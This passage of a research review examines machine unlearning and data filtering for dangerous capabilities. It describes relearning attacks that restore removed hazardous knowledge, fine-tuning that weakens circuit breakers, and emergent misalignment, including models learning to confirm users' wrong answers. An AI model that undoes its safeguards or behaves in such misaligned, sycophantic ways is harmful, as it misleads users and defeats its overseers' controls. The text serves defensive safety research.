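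The test would therefore need to keep rewarding the skill while penalizing the expert, which the outline doesn't specify. Otherwise, the skill could fade because nothing maintained it. The test would also need to run long enough to detect the skill moving slowly to other components, and to measure the skill at the end with the expert switched off.

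## Tests of whether a removed capability returns after training

Researchers have run many tests simpler than the one Watts and Sokol propose. They take a finished model, remove a capability and try to get it back. These restrictions apply to the whole model, not to one component among unrestricted ones. The removal may leave much of the knowledge in the weights, where a little further training can restore it. A user can also put the missing information in the prompt, or the model may infer it from what the developer left in the training data.

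A tester learns more from a successful recovery than from a failed one. If an hour of retraining restores the capability, the restriction doesn't stop anyone who can retrain for an hour, whereas a failed attempt shows only that an hour of that kind of retraining wasn't enough.

### Retraining on other facts

Even a successful recovery can mislead, because the retraining may have taught the capability from scratch. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. They count this fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning would have been no different, apart from the randomness of training, had the true year been 1949. In symbols,

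$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is information, as before.

Nobody can calculate how much information about the removed facts remains in a real network's weights, so Deeb and Roger approximate it. They collect facts that don't help in guessing one another, unlearn all of them, retrain the model on four fifths and test it on the rest. Any accuracy above chance on the test facts must then come from information that unlearning left in the weights.

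The experiments mostly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing, and each test was run twice with different questions held out. The questions covered dates of twentieth-century events, academic subjects and hazardous knowledge, all of which the model had learned in pretraining. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on other text, and training on wrong answers. The experiments included only unlearned models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other material. After retraining, every unlearned model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

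The 88% ratio includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80% on four-choice questions, 88% of that is 70.4%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing gives a compensation share of (70.4 − 25)/(80 − 25) = 0.83, whereas a model that guessed at random would have a ratio of 31%. By either measure, most of the knowledge was still there. When Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU unlearning until accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the dates.

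The result was different when the researchers invented people with random birth years and fine-tuned the model on them before unlearning. The ratio was below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birth years reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so those two methods may have nearly removed the facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes to a model, which are easy to reverse. A benchmark built on invented facts may therefore make an unlearning method look better than it is.

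*BLADE* (2026) introduces an unlearning method and tests it on TOFU, a set of fictitious facts. The unlearning from both BLADE and a rival method weakened after one pass of retraining on the forgotten facts, but this retraining could have taught the model some of those facts from scratch.

Deeb and Roger also checked their test on a model whose knowledge they had deliberately hidden. They trained only the lower half of the layers on the birthdays until the model scored 98%, then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the upper half. Accuracy fell to 35% on those birthdays and was 82% on the ones they wanted to keep. Retraining raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays back to 83%.

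Retraining a model on some of the removed facts and testing it on the others can miss hidden knowledge. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some might not uncover the rest. The test also needs facts that can be learned independently, so it doesn't work for a skill such as programming, where learning from one example helps with the others.

### When little comes back

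A model may recover little after retraining even when unlearning did not work as intended. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), researchers retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much accuracy each regained on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points, and one unlearned with a variant of RMU regained 30. Versions that unlearning had barely changed regained almost nothing because they had lost almost nothing. Versions that had lost their general abilities also regained little because they no longer worked well at anything. Ranking methods by the smallest gain could therefore put useless and destructive methods at the top.

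A fairer comparison starts from models that have forgotten equally well. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) does this with Deeb and Roger's test. It pairs models with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten questions and similar damage to ordinary text prediction, then compares their accuracy after retraining. On both datasets compared this way, the paper's addition to an existing unlearning method lowered accuracy after retraining.

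The amount of retraining data also matters. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that accuracy on forgotten visual questions rose only from 29.3% to 30.6% after retraining on a fifth of the forgotten data. The researchers call this robust, but more knowledge returned as they increased the portion from 10% to 30%.

A model can resist one kind of recovery but not another. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a test by Łucki and colleagues in which an unlearned model's accuracy on hazardous biology returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning, without changes to its weights. They concluded that current unlearning methods, like refusal training, mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it.

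### Copying the behaviour into a new network

If the knowledge survives in the old weights, a developer can try to keep the behaviour but discard the weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* through distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's outputs.

Researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, 2 billion tokens in all, and tried to remove the Korean. They trained a second model on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy its predictions in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they retrained both on Korean for up to 500 steps, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. But a randomly initialized network trained to copy the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. They found the same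 pattern in arithmetic, where they kept addition and subtraction and removed multiplication and division.

The earlier network that multiplies a reading of z by p and then by q behaves the same way. With q set to 0, it relearned z in 11 steps because p was still 1. A new network that starts with p = q = 0.01 barely changes its weights when it learns to copy the old network's output of 0, so it still needs about 35 steps to learn z.

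A real developer wouldn't have an English-only model to copy, and one who did could simply release it. So Lee, Foote and colleagues unlearned the capability with standard methods, using labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and trained a new network on the unlearned model's outputs. The new networks resisted relearning much better than the models they had copied, and some came close to the resistance of a model trained on filtered data. Their resistance depended on how good the unlearning was. In arithmetic, RMU left 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on the ones to remove, while MaxEnt left 80% and 1.3%. The network that copied the RMU model resisted relearning less well than the one that copied the MaxEnt model.

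The full procedure amounts to training a second model from scratch. To save compute, the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it, and then repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. If α is 0.6 and β is 0, the network with p = 1 and q = 0 becomes one with p = 0.4 and q = 0. It then relearns z in 18 steps, which is between 11 and 35. In the real experiments, larger α also gave more resistance and required more repair. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a filtered one and took 60–80% of the compute of training from scratch.

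That saving applies only if the original model already exists. A developer who trains it and then repairs it uses 1.6 to 1.8 times the compute of a single training run on filtered data. The method makes more sense for a developer who finds out late that a capability is dangerous, or who can't label enough text to filter the training data. Many developers already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, and could apply unlearning first with little extra compute.

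The evidence is weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a model the researchers hadn't pretrained. They applied the partial version to it and tested it with seven kinds of relearning attack. It relearned hazardous knowledge more slowly, but its score on the general knowledge test MMLU was 4.88% lower, and other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. The researchers attribute the weaker result to the small amount of distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as pretraining.

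### Filtered data and information in the prompt

If the training data is filtered, the model never learns the material, so no old weights contain it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights, trained on 550 billion tokens. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents. The stricter version dropped every flagged document, while another used a small classifier to decide which of the later training documents to drop. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

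Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, so the researchers used 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the choices alone. They also used 1,076 questions on which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on these questions.

The researchers then retrained the models on 24,453 documents about the missing subject. The documents contained about 150 million tokens of distinct text, compared with half a million in GRAM's recovery test, and two passes over them totaled 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia text weakened circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal response to harmful text, but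 had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

The researchers don't consider 10,000 steps a large budget, since anyone able to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, because the public dataset and test questions together cost over $200,000 to make. They also say that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst case.

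Filtering was much less effective when the information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the prompt included the abstract, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand biology text. Models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering even with the abstract in the prompt. But after fine-tuning, none of the defences prevented the models from using the abstract.

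The researchers think that a person who can give a model a search tool could do the search themselves, so the model adds little. This argument is less convincing if the model mainly helps by explaining and combining what the search finds. A company that keeps its weights private can make use of the weakness by giving trusted users' models access to a database of sensitive material and withholding it from everyone else.

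Whether filtering works also depends on what the developer wants to remove. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models did not consistently resist attacks better than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* conjectures that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which don't require precise knowledge. In the same paper, adding documents with false biology to the training data gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because it familiarized the models with the subject.

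### Inferring a withheld fact

A model might also work out a missing fact from documents that each seem harmless. Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). In one task, they gave five cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements about their distance and direction from known cities at least 2,000 km away. Distances to three known cities are usually enough to locate a hidden one, but no statement named it. Across 10 fine-tuned models, the models gave the correct name 56% of the time when asked for it directly.

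Another task used variables that are each 0 or 1. The training data gave only whether sums of several variables were odd or even. For example, suppose X1 + X2 is odd, X2 + X3 is even and X1 + X2 + X3 is odd. No single one of these facts reveals the value of any variable, but the first and third imply that X3 is 0. The second then implies that X2 is 0, so X1 is 1. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%. The product of x₁ and x₂ in the earlier example was hidden in the same way.

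GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks run on both. In one of these, a model had to learn whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time, which takes at least 122 flips to decide with 90% confidence. The researchers could tell which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models had trained on. Performance was poor on a task with two unnamed functions, though still better than guessing. When the researchers put up to 200 training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task. The inference therefore probably happened during fine-tuning, which left no written reasoning to check.

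These tasks were in some ways easier than inferring a dangerous fact. The models already knew about Paris and only had to connect it with a code name. The training data also consisted of thousands of relevant examples, whereas hints about a pathogen would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents. But the models also learned functions such as x + 883, which they are unlikely to have seen often.

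Treutlein and colleagues considered the models of 2024 unlikely to infer facts this way in situations that matter for safety, but later work has found related abilities. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to make risky choices could describe themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues also trained a model to give nineteenth-century bird names, which made it act as if it came from that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to make inferences about later examples. This evidence is indirect because most of these inferences concern how a model behaves, and none recovers a dangerous fact withheld from pretraining.

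The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* provide a more direct test. Their training data still contained plenty of ordinary biology, so they could in principle have inferred some of the missing facts. Their chance-level scores suggest that they inferred few of them, although a more capable model might infer more.

*DETER* (2026) argues against relying on filtering alone, because filtering leaves some text behind and stricter filtering would also remove material that teaches abilities the developer wants to keep. Its method interrupts pretraining at regular intervals with a few steps that suppress the forbidden subject. The researchers measure resistance by how much fine-tuning compute an adversary needs to reach a chosen level of error on that subject. This measure is easier to compare with Google DeepMind's gold standard than a pass-or-fail result.

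Inference also limits what unlearning can guarantee. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may combine harmless pieces of knowledge for a harmful purpose, which is the problem Spera's theorem formalizes. They add that unlearning those pieces too could strongly affect their beneficial uses.

### Constraining the later training

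A company that keeps its weights private can also limit what later fine-tuning changes. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to do this. They wanted a model to learn a new task without emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. For each method, they had a set of examples of good behaviour less than a quarter the size of the task data.

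One method, a drift penalty, adds a cost whenever the model's predictions on the good examples differ from those of the original model. Another, gradient projection, removes the part of each update that would affect the good examples:

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot a}{a \cdot a}\,a$$

Here g is the task gradient and a is the gradient on the good examples. If g is (3, 4) and a is (1, 0), the update uses (0, 4), so the first weight doesn't change. For a small enough step, the error on the good examples stays the same.

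A penalty hinders the task if the task needs the penalised weights. Suppose the task is to raise a weight w from 0 to 1, but the protected behaviour needs w to stay at 0. With a penalty of strength λ, training minimises (1 − w)² + λw², so w settles at 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 1, w rises to 0.5 and the task error falls by 75%. If λ is 9, w rises only to 0.1, but the task error falls by just 19%. If there were a spare weight v that the protected behaviour didn't use, v could learn the whole task while w stayed at 0. Spare weights would therefore help here, although they made a restriction on knowledge easy to get around.

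In one experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice while trying to keep it well behaved on other subjects, as a stand-in for behaviour that is useful in one setting and dangerous elsewhere. They had about 300 examples of good behaviour. Simply mixing these into the training data made the model slightly worse on other subjects. Giving the examples more weight improved its general behaviour, but the model then learned the task less well. All the methods faced this trade-off. The drift penalty and a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers did best.

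In another experiment, they trained Gemma, a model with 2 billion weights, on problems about greatest common divisors. In the training data, users sometimes proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it, but users never proposed a wrong one. The model got better at mathematics but also started to confirm wrong answers, even about capital cities and medicine. To protect against this, the researchers used examples in which the model corrected mistakes about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best balance this time, but the ranking is uncertain because each method had only six training runs and the confidence intervals were wide.

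The protection mostly covered subjects close to the good examples. Only corrections about greatest common divisors stopped the model from confirming wrong answers about greatest common divisors. The researchers reproduced this pattern with a simple colour rule that applied to seven categories of words. When they reversed the rule for words about positive emotions, accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding one word from another category usually restored the rule for that word and little else. A developer who protects a few examples of a behaviour therefore can't assume that the rest of the behaviour is protected.

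*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) also found that a drift penalty reduces emergent misalignment. But the penalty kept the model from learning the harder levels of a task with unusual rules, so some customers would get worse results if a company applied it to all of them. The researchers got the best results by interleaving carefully selected safety examples with the task data. Mixing in safety examples failed in the medical experiment, but the choice of examples may explain much of the difference, since Azarbal and colleagues also did better with a more diverse set.

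The trade-off may be milder when the developer can stop training early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 openly available models. The models learned the task before they started to misbehave, and stopping early usually avoided the misbehaviour while keeping over 90% of task performance. When intermediate versions of a model were unavailable, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

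Longer training can also defeat a constraint that works at first. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), researchers identified internal features that contribute to emergent misalignment and penalized the model whenever fine-tuning strengthened them beyond their original level, but left everything else free to change. The misalignment could re-emerge when training continued for long enough, which is consistent with the unpenalized parts of the model compensating.
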